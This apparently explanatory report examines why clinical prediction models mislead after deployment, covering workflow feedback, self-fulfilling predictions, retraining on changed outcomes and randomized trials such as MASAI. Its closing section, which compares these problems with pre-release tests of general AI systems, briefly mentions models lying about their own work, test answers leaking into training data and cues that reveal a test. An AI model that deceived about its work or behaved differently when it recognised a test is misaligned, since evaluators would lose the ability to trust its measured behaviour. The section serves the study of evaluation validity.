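When staff act on a model's prediction, they can change the patient's outcome, and the hospital then judges the model against results that the model helped to bring about. This is workflow feedback, the effect of a model's output on the decisions, outcomes and records later used to judge or retrain the model. Label leakage, dataset shift and incomplete data feeds don't change the patient's outcome. A prediction is self-defeating if acting on it makes the predicted outcome less likely, and self-fulfilling if acting on it makes that outcome more likely. Neither can happen in a silent deployment, because nobody sees the output.

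### A useful model that looks worse

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients and flags 100 of them. Under usual care, 50 of the flagged patients would have the event it predicts, and so would 25 of the other 900. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 30 of those 50 events.

| | If nobody acts | After staff act |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged patients | 50 | 20 |
| Events among the other 900 | 25 | 25 |
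| PPV | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 44% |
| Specificity | 95% | 92% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Negative predictive value | 97% | 97% |

(This model gives only two scores, flagged or not, so its AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who avoid the event.)

The model flagged the same patients in both columns, but the 30 whose events the treatment prevented now count as false alarms. If the treatment had prevented all 50 events, the PPV would have been zero, and a hospital that judged the alert by its PPV might have switched it off.

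In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect with a published hospital model. They assumed that staff treated some of the flagged patients who had gone untreated, and changed some of those patients' bad outcomes to good ones. As they raised the share treated and the treatment's success rate towards 100%, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the predictions never changed. It fell below 0.5 because flagged patients ended up having bad outcomes less often than other patients. No real treatment works every time, so 0.24 is an extreme case.

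### Recovering the original accuracy

Ansari and colleagues also give a correction:

PPV without feedback = observed PPV − (model's effect on the event rate / alert rate)

In the example, the model lowered the event rate from 7.5% to 4.5%, an effect of −0.03, and the alert rate was 0.10. The corrected PPV is therefore 0.20 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.50. Similar formulas give the corrected sensitivity and specificity, and applying them at every threshold gives the corrected AUROC.

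The 0.03 is hard to find because the hospital observes only the 4.5%. The hospital could use the event rate from before deployment, but that works only if nothing else has changed. Duke's death rate nearly halved before clinicians could see the score. If they had been able to see it, the whole fall would have looked like the model's effect in a before-and-after comparison.

Ansari and colleagues instead work from the effect of the treatment:

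model's effect = (treatment effect × share treated, after deployment) − (treatment effect × share treated, before deployment)

The treatment effect is the average change in risk among patients treated in that period. If the hospital treated nobody before deployment and all 100 flagged patients afterwards, and treatment lowers their risk by 30 percentage points, the model's effect is −0.30 × 0.10 = −0.03.

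So the hospital has to know how well the treatment works in these patients. Unless it has a randomized trial of the treatment, it must estimate this from ordinary records. Doctors tend to treat the patients who worry them most, often for reasons that nobody wrote down, which can skew the estimate. Any error in the estimate carries over into the calculated PPV. If the hospital in the example believed that the treatment lowered risk by 40 points, it would calculate a PPV of 60%.

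The error is smaller when the model adds few treatments for each alert. Ansari and colleagues argue that it is close to zero in an intensive care unit that is always full, where a model can change who gets a bed but not how many people do. They assume that the estimate is equally biased for patients treated before and after deployment, which is doubtful if the model changes which patients are treated.

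The method also requires a yes-or-no outcome, one prediction per patient, and a model that affects care only through its alerts. The one-prediction requirement excludes sepsis models that recalculate a score every 15 minutes. The last requirement is not met if staff treat unflagged patients less because the absence of an alert reassures them.

In a test with a million simulated patients, when the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was about 40% too low and the observed positive predictive value about 65% too low. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. However, the simulated clinicians gave no weight to signs of risk that only they could see, so the test left out the main difficulty with real records.

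### A harmful model with a rising AUROC

Feedback can also hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped.

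The following numbers are invented, for 500 patients with each kind of tumour.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get radiotherapy | Everyone | Slow-growing tumours only |
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 300 | 300 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 200 | 100 |
| AUROC for survival | 0.60 | 0.71 |

A hundred more patients die within six months, and the AUROC goes up because the two groups now differ more. Anyone monitoring the model by its AUROC would conclude that the deployment had gone well.

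Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment, which is narrower than the usual meaning. They call it harmful to a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one. Their results assume that there are two groups of patients, whose mix stays the same, and that the hospital used to treat everybody or nobody but now treats only the group with the higher predicted probability. Under these assumptions, treatment changes for only one group, and the change in AUROC shows whether that group's outcomes moved towards or away from the other group's, which is enough to tell whether the deployment did harm.

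| Who gets treatment under the model | Treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a high predicted risk | Everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a high predicted risk | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |

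The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. The alert that prevented 30 events belongs in the bottom row, where a falling AUROC is a good sign. The table does not depend on the model's accuracy on past records, so excellent performance in external validation does not rule out harm.

If a treatment helps everybody and the hospital gives it to high-risk patients, the AUROC falls. So for a sepsis alert to do harm while its AUROC rises, the treatment must hurt some of the patients who get it. Harm alongside a rising AUROC is more likely where doctors withhold treatment from people with a poor outlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the real example of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is intended to identify the worst cases so that doctors can spare them aggressive treatment they expect to be futile. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a more extreme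 case, in which a high predicted chance of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. The prediction then counts as correct, and nobody can tell from the record whether the patient would have lived with treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated outcomes for many combinations of risk and treatment effect. Even with moderate treatment effects, some models were harmful while their AUROC stayed the same or rose, in some cases by more than 0.1. The calculations used no patient data, so they don't show how often this happens in hospitals.

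Few real hospitals treated everybody or nobody before they adopted a model, and van Amsterdam and colleagues do not recommend their table for evaluating new models. They prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model. They also suggest that a low AUROC after deployment, such as Michigan's result for Epic's first sepsis model, could mean that treatment succeeded. That is unlikely to be the main reason for Michigan's result, because the same version also did poorly in at least one health system where it ran silently and could not have affected treatment.

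### When calibration holds before and after

Calibration would have exposed the problem in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and after deployment only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result for their two-group setting. A model that was calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either the treatment policy did not change or the treatment makes no difference. The reason is simple:

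change in a group's risk = change in the share treated × effect of the treatment

If the predictions were right before deployment and are still right after it, the group's risk has not changed, so one of the two factors on the right must be zero. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

Part of this conclusion holds for more than two groups, regardless of how many inputs the model has or how doctors decide whom to treat. When a model is calibrated, its average predicted risk equals the event rate. If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment and the mix of scores stays the same, the average prediction also stays the same, so the event rate cannot have changed. Some patients could still have benefited while others with the same score were harmed.

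The argument that the model is useless because the event rate did not change is weaker. Suppose the cancer centre had stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumours, who benefited little from it. Survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated, but those patients would have avoided the side effects. The centre's aim was to reduce overtreatment.

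Other changes can also hide a model's benefit. If flagged patients start arriving sicker in ways the model doesn't measure, and treatment brings their risk back down to the predicted level, the model looks calibrated even though it is preventing events. Calibration can also worsen even if predictions don't affect treatment. EuroSCORE's calibration deteriorated as surgery and the care around it improved, and those improvements could have happened without the score.

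Small treatment effects are hard to distinguish from chance. Among 100 patients who each have a 50% risk, the number of events typically varies by about five in either direction, so the model would still look calibrated if treatment prevented three or four events.

Even a calibrated prediction can mislead a doctor deciding whether to treat someone, because it doesn't show what treatment past patients received. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example in which a decision maker who would rightly have treated a patient sees a perfectly calibrated prediction, concludes that the treatment works less well than it does, and withholds it. When told how much treatment past patients had received, the same decision maker interprets the prediction correctly and treats the patient. Developers could reduce this risk by reporting how often the patients in their training data received the relevant treatments.

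### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

Hospitals often retrain a model when its performance drops. If it dropped because treatment worked, retraining can bring back the events that the first model prevented. Suppose the hospital in the opening example flags every patient with a predicted risk above 30% and retrains the model on each new set of records.

| Model | Predicted risk for the 100 patients | Does it flag them? | Events among them |
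|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | Yes | 20 |
| Second, trained on the first model's results | 20% | No | 50 |
| Third, trained on the second model's results | 50% | Yes | 20 |

The second model's 20% risk estimate is correct for those patients in its training data, but their risk was that low only because the first model had prompted staff to treat them. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) calls this "naive model replacement".

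The same thing could happen to ASPRE, a score that doctors use early in pregnancy to decide who should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia. Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) points out that women with high scores take aspirin, so fewer of them develop the condition. A score refitted to these outcomes could therefore seriously underestimate the risk for similar women.

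When a prediction is self-fulfilling, retraining strengthens the original error. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model gives a patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the hospital refuses ECMO and the patient dies. After five years of such refusals, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for these patients. If ECMO improved during those years, the records would not show it, because none of these patients had received it.

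The main attempt to measure the effect of retraining is *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), a simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues. They used the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston and varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked. After a single retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, with the threshold set each time to catch 90% of deaths. If a model started with 80% specificity, those losses would raise false alarms from 20 per 100 survivors to between 27 and 51.

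Using one model can also make another less accurate. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a kidney injury model, then trained a new mortality model on the resulting records. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the records include patients who looked likely to die but survived. When the two models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

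The ranges are wide because they depend on assumptions about clinicians and treatments, and a real hospital rarely knows in advance which assumptions fit it. The simulation shows that one retraining can do substantial damage, but the 39% is not a forecast for any particular hospital. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. They advise developers to simulate their updating plan at each site before using it, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*.

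Ansari and colleagues warn that trying to fix the problem by adding the treatment to the model's inputs can make it worse. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so the model may associate treatment with higher risk and raise its prediction for patients whose risk the treatment has just lowered. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that estimate what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. Those models need large trials, or records that contain every important reason doctors treated some patients and not others.

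### Performative prediction

Performative prediction is the general theory of models that change what they predict. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Perdomo and colleagues introduced the concept for predictive models. Ordinary machine learning minimizes a model's error on a fixed dataset. In performative prediction, using a model changes the data, so the model that was best for the old data may fit the new data poorly. Using a retrained model then changes the data again.

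This cycle can settle down. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining would return the same model. The patients who alternated between 50% and 20% never reached such a point, because the hospital treated either all of them or none. Suppose that staff instead treat a share of the group equal to its predicted risk *r*, and that treating the whole group would still lower its risk from 50% to 20%. Then a stable prediction has to satisfy

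*r* = 0.50 − 0.30 × *r*

which gives *r* ≈ 0.38. Repeated retraining would move the prediction from 50% to 35%, then to 39.5%, and eventually to about 38%.

At that point the model is calibrated and retraining no longer changes it, but 38 of the 100 patients have the event. Treating all of them would have reduced that to 20. Stability is therefore a poor goal for a hospital if it means worse outcomes. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) similarly objects to making equilibrium the aim and argues for continuous involvement by the institutions that use the model. The earlier result about calibration doesn't apply to every calibrated model in use. The model here, for example, is calibrated on the outcomes that follow its predictions, but it would have been wrong about the original patients, whose risk was 50%.

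### What deployed models show

Most of the evidence on workflow feedback comes from theory and simulation, partly because hospitals have had few chances to observe it in real deployments. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* reports that few of the models researchers develop reach clinical use, and that many of those in use have no plan for updating.

Scotland's SPARRA score shows how hard the effect is to measure, even with national data. It predicts each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year, and general practitioners can look it up. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was trained on the records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. Doctors could see version 3 scores throughout that period. If they used them to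 prevent admissions, version 4 learned risks that were too low for the patients whom version 3 had helped.

Nobody knows how large this effect was, because no comparable group of patients went without a score. It may well have been small. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) contrasts SPARRA, which predicts an outcome that is not imminent, with a sepsis alert in intensive care, where staff may intervene within 15 minutes.

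Feedback also complicates the comparison between the two versions. Version 4 had an AUROC of 0.799, against 0.781 for version 3, on data from years when doctors could see version 3's scores. Version 4 may have had an advantage because, unlike version 3, it had learned from outcomes that already included doctors' responses to those scores. To avoid underestimating anyone's risk, Liley and colleagues propose showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which slightly worsens AUROC and calibration. This is a sensible precaution, although it keeps version 3's overestimates for any patients whose risk has fallen for reasons other than doctors' responses to the score.

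Some deployments have shown little sign of feedback. Preventing blood clots could have distorted the Vanderbilt trial's results, but the trial found no visible prevention. The sepsis rate also held steady after four health systems switched on Epic's second model. However, the rate could also have held steady if the alerts prevented some cases and led staff to record others they would have missed.

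Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid's recommendation that health systems track which patients' care a prediction has influenced. Without such a record, researchers can't tell which outcomes are safe to use for training.

The clearest measurements come from randomized trials of software that reads electrocardiograms, which measured how often a disease was diagnosed rather than prevented. The software looks for a low ejection fraction, meaning that the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Doctors confirm this with an ultrasound scan. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a trial of 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan that randomized whether doctors saw the software's result. Among the patients it flagged as high-risk, 13.0% had a new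 diagnosis within 30 days when doctors saw the result, compared with 8.9% when they did not.

If a hospital counts an alert as correct only when a new diagnosis follows, the same software has a PPV of 8.9% in one group and 13.0% in the other. The alerts helped doctors find existing heart weakness by directing scans to the right patients, without increasing the overall number of scans. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* attributes the improvement mainly to more cardiology consultations for high-risk patients. The effect extends beyond one hospital. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* pooled three trials with 37,467 participants and found 36% more new diagnoses when doctors had access to the results (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%).

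A silent deployment of this software would have produced the lower PPV, because every flagged patient with an undiagnosed weak heart would have counted as a false alarm. To estimate the PPV fairly, researchers would have to scan all the flagged patients, or a random sample of them, whether or not a doctor had asked for a scan.

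## Why accurate predictions do not always improve care

The electrocardiogram software in the Taiwan trial led to more diagnoses because doctors saw its results, ordered the right scans and found a condition they could confirm. An accurate prediction helps a patient only if the tool runs, someone sees its output in time, believes it and can act on it, and the action works.

### How modest losses multiply

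In an invented example, 1,000 hospital patients will deteriorate unless they get early treatment, and nobody would treat them early without an alert.

| Step | Share who get through | Patients remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The tool runs on usable data | 95% | 950 |
| It flags the patient | 80% | 760 |
| A clinician sees the alert in time | 90% | 684 |
| The clinician believes it | 80% | 547 |
| The clinician can act on it | 80% | 438 |
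| The treatment works | 25% | 109 |

Retrospective validation measures only the second step. If the tool flagged every patient, the number who benefit would rise from 109 to 137. If it still flagged 80% but no patients were lost at the three steps that depend on clinicians, 190 would benefit. If staff would have treated half of the 438 patients in time anyway, only about 55 would benefit because of the alert.

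Losses in practice can be much larger. In the Vanderbilt trial, ward teams started the blood thinner in only about a quarter of the hospital stays where the specialists advised it.

The remaining benefit is also hard to detect. If these 1,000 patients make up 5% of admissions, the alert lowers the rate of deterioration from 5.0% to about 4.5%. A randomized trial would need more than 23,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The Vanderbilt trial had about 8,700 stays per group and a much rarer outcome.

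The steps also affect one another. Staff tend to pay less attention to alerts when many of them are false, as most sepsis alerts are. This is called alert fatigue. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold so that the tool flags 90% of the patients instead of 80%, but the extra false alarms reduce the share of alerts that clinicians believe from 80% to 65%. The tool then catches more cases and its AUROC is the same, but 100 patients benefit instead of 109.

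Researchers seldom measure these middle steps. In *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, Navarro-Ballester (2026) separates technical, workflow and clinical validity, and argues that most radiology studies assess only the first. The article is a perspective and presents no original data, but Xu and colleagues found measures of workflow or process in only 13 of the 275 publications they reviewed. Their selection favoured prospective trials, deployments and reviews, so the share in the whole literature is probably lower.

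### Retinopathy screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and treatment works best before symptoms appear. Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Half of them practise in Bangkok, and most patients live at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work. A tool that reads retinal photographs in a local clinic could therefore be very useful. The same study tested Google's algorithm on 25,326 past images from the national screening programme, all clear enough to grade.

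For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were using the system. In the first six months, it rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Many clinics took the photographs in rooms that staff could not darken properly. Slow internet connections delayed the uploads while patients queued. When the system rejected an image, it recommended seeing a specialist, which could mean a long journey for somebody with healthy eyes, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

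Rejecting a blurred image is safer than guessing, but the tool's accuracy figure then covers only the images it accepts. If a tool catches 90% of cases in those images and rejects a fifth of all images, it catches only 72% of cases overall, assuming the disease is equally common among patients with rejected images. Cases among the rejected images are missed unless the clinic follows up those patients. The retrospective study could not measure this loss because it included only gradable images.

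*From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter to AI developers, concluded from the fieldwork that the technology "isn't working well in production yet". Two years later, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported a prospective test in the national programme. The system caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for retina specialists who graded the images, and both had a specificity of about 95%.

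These results are compatible. The algorithm could read a usable photograph about as well as a specialist, as the retrospective study had suggested, but lighting, internet connections and distance to a hospital determined how many patients could benefit. Neither study measured whether screening saved patients' sight.

### Sepsis alerts and how fast clinicians responded

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals whom the system had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points (about a fifth) lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

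The study, often cited as evidence that a sepsis alert saves lives, compared patients whose alerts got a fast response with patients whose alerts got a slow response or none. It did not compare patients with and without alerts. Clinicians probably respond faster when a patient has typical signs of sepsis, and patients with an illness that is hard to diagnose may do worse even if the response is fast. A well-staffed ward may both answer alerts faster and provide better care in other ways. Adjusting for recorded severity can't remove unrecorded differences between the groups.

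If the association is causal, the benefit came from staff responding to the alert, so a hospital can't expect the same benefit from installing the software alone. A better test would randomly assign some hospitals or wards to use an alert and record response times in each.

### Polyp detection inside and outside controlled trials

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Detection software draws a box around suspicious tissue on the live video. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

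*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews two randomized trials in which software raised the adenoma detection rate. The rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in the first trial, which had 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the second, which had 1,058. In the first trial, the gain was concentrated in adenomas smaller than 10 mm. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

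Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023) got a different result in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance in a Pragmatic Implementation Trial*. The trial was pragmatic, meaning that it tested the software under ordinary working conditions. The detection rate was about 40% when the software was available, compared with about 42% in earlier examinations without it.

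These doctors started from almost the same detection rate as the doctors in the trial where detection rose to 54.8%, so they were probably not too skilled to benefit from the software. More likely, doctors in a controlled trial consider the boxes more carefully because they know researchers are watching how they use the software. In routine practice, they may dismiss a box quickly, or search less carefully because they expect the software to catch what they miss. The study did not randomize patients, though, so other changes between the two periods could have hidden a small gain.

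Using the software may also change how doctors work without it. Sánchez cites a study in which the detection rate in unassisted examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began using AI routinely. A before-and-after comparison like this is weak evidence of lost skill. If the effect is real, a hospital that compares assisted with unassisted examinations after deployment would overstate the benefit, because the unassisted ones would have got worse.

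### Trusting the output too little or too much

An accurate tool can leave its user's performance unchanged. In a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, an older chatbot model. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access could therefore have given better answers, but they either failed to get them from the model or did not accept them.

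More trust alone would not solve this. Sánchez also reports experiments in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained to use AI. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Clinicians benefit from a tool only if they follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong, and average accuracy does not measure whether they can tell the difference.

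### Mammography screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) is the best example of a tool that worked in practice. It randomized almost 106,000 women in Sweden's national screening programme between April 2021 and December 2022. Normally, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. In the AI group, the commercial product Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores and decided which women to recall for further tests.

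*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

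| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| PPV of a recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The trial was designed to show that AI would cause at most 20% more interval cancers. The ratio for interval cancers was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met that target but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

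The interval rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomization should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so, apart from chance, the other 65 must be cancers that were still undetected in the control group. Some will be found at later screenings, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises measured sensitivity, so the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% doesn't show how much women benefited. Encouragingly, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. None of the trial's reports included deaths from breast cancer as an outcome.

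#### How the radiologists used the scores

Much of the chain was in place before the software was introduced. A radiologist opens every mammogram anyway, so nobody has to notice an extra alert. A woman with a suspicious image goes to an existing clinic for further tests. When the software failed to produce a score, which happened for 0.7% of the AI group, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

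Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain how they tried to use the scores to help radiologists read more accurately. People tend to miss things they rarely find. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found about one cancer per 14 examinations in the top risk group and one per 1,000 in the rest. The researchers expected that knowing the score would make radiologists more suspicious of examinations in the top risk group and less likely to recall healthy women in the rest.

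To limit distraction and automation bias, the software could mark suspicious areas only on the riskiest 30% or so of examinations, and radiologists were told to look at the image before switching the marks on. They were also told to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 39% of these women. Recalling everyone the software flagged would have produced far more false positives.

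The gain may have grown with practice. The first report found 20% more cancers with AI. Subtracting its counts from the final totals leaves about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without among the last 26,000 women, a gain of more than 50%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use and trust the tool, but the change is small enough to be due to chance.

Other ways of using AI in screening have given different results. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier prospective studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which detection rose by only 4–5%. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* compared several workflows in the United Kingdom. An additional human read, prompted by the AI, found more cancers but raised the workload by 6% and recalls by 11%. The researchers also modelled, but did not run, a workflow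 in which the AI decided which examinations needed only one human reader. It would have cut the workload by up to 44% and missed one cancer.

### Why the earlier mammography studies were a better guide

Retrospective studies had predicted several of the Swedish results fairly well. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes one that simulated single reading for examinations with scores of 1 to 7. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an earlier version of Transpara on the previous mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers.

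| | Retrospective studies | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers in the top risk group | 87–90% | 85% |
| Change in readings | −33% (scores 1–7 read once) | −44% (scores 1–9 read once) |
| Change in recalls | −12% | +8%, not significant |
| Change in interval cancers | −5% to −19%, depending on the threshold | −12% (−35% to +18%) |
| Change in cancers found at screening | No loss | +29% |

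Workload was the easiest outcome to predict because it depends almost entirely on the share of examinations that only one radiologist reads. The agreement on interval cancers is limited evidence that the forecasts were accurate, because the trial's confidence interval includes the whole range of forecasts as well as no effect.

Still, the 2021 team's forecast was cautious. The software gave the top score to 143 of the 429 earlier mammograms, so a less cautious team would have predicted a one-third reduction. The 2021 team counted only the 83 cases in which the software had marked the right place and radiologists could see at least a subtle sign of the cancer in hindsight. They warned that even this was theoretical, since a radiologist might ignore a correct mark.

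The data were also less prone to the problems that affect hospital alerts. A screening mammogram is complete before anyone reads it, whereas blood results and notes arrive over days. Most women come because of a routine invitation, so having a mammogram doesn't imply that a doctor suspected cancer. Biopsies confirm the cancers, so the diagnoses are less open to dispute than those of sepsis. The interval cancer study also used women from the same part of Sweden as the trial, including women from two of the trial's four screening sites.

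These advantages do not guarantee success. An older generation of computer-aided detection did the same job in the same setting, but Lång and colleagues (2023) report that it raised false positives and costs so much that its use could not be justified. The newer software seems more accurate, and the Swedish trial also gave it a different role.

The retrospective studies were a poor guide to how many more cancers radiologists would find. Old screening records include the cancers that radiologists caught and those that surfaced later. They don't include cancers that everybody missed and that had yet to cause symptoms, so a simulation can't give a tool credit for finding these. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of Transpara was better than an older one at recognizing cancers that radiologists had already found,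 but no better at recognizing those they had missed. The newer version placed 93.5% of screen-detected cancers in the top risk group, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but both placed about 45% of interval cancers there.

MASAI's results may not apply everywhere either. Sixteen radiologists, most of them experienced, did all the reading at one centre, with one brand of scanner and one AI product. England began a much larger trial in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

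### What reviews of randomized trials found

Few of the AI devices authorized in the United States are linked to any registered prospective trial, let alone a randomized one. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) found that eight of 20 studies included a live or prospective evaluation, and seven relied only on retrospective validation.

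Most published trials are favourable. In the review by Han and colleagues, 70 of 86 trials (81%) were positive. If researchers had left one null trial unpublished for every one they published, the true share would be 69%. Nobody knows how many trials are missing, but the calculation suggests that publication bias would have to be severe for positive trials to be a minority.

The choice of outcome is a bigger problem. Most of the positive results concerned how much disease doctors found or how accurately they diagnosed it. By this standard, the two controlled colonoscopy trials succeeded, even though nobody knows whether the tools prevented any cancer. Some trials are also designed to show only that a tool is not much worse than usual care, as MASAI was for interval cancers. That result can be useful when the tool saves work, but it is not evidence of better health.

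Most of the trials also took place at a single centre, often with motivated staff. Developers are more likely to pay for a trial of a tool that already looks promising. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that an untested tool will help patients at an ordinary hospital. Saleem and colleagues found that successful adoption depended more consistently on whether the tool was integrated with the record system, whether it fitted the staff's work and whether clinicians were involved than on the algorithm's performance alone.

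## Which of these failures recur in pre-release tests of general AI systems

Developers test general AI systems before release to support claims about what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how often it will cause harm. They might test whether a model can break into a computer network or whether it lies about its own work, or estimate that it gives two deceptive replies per 100,000 conversations. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on such tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

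Bengio and colleagues name three limits of these tests. Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a score, do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. Good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. Testers also cannot anticipate every failure, because people use these systems in so many ways. In one experiment they cite, models tuned to sound warmer made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about the same on benchmarks.

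Most of the causes found in hospitals have a counterpart here.

| Cause in hospitals | Counterpart in general AI systems |
|---|---|
| Label leakage | Test answers in the training data, and cues that reveal a test |
| Different patients and practice | Real users' prompts |
| Live data feeds | Tools, standing instructions and surrounding software |
| Disputed definition of the outcome | A benchmark that does not measure what its name says |
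| Workflow feedback | Users and developers who adapt |

### Test answers in the training data

Benchmark contamination occurs when a language model's training data contains the test answers. As with label leakage, this helps the model on the test but not in actual use.

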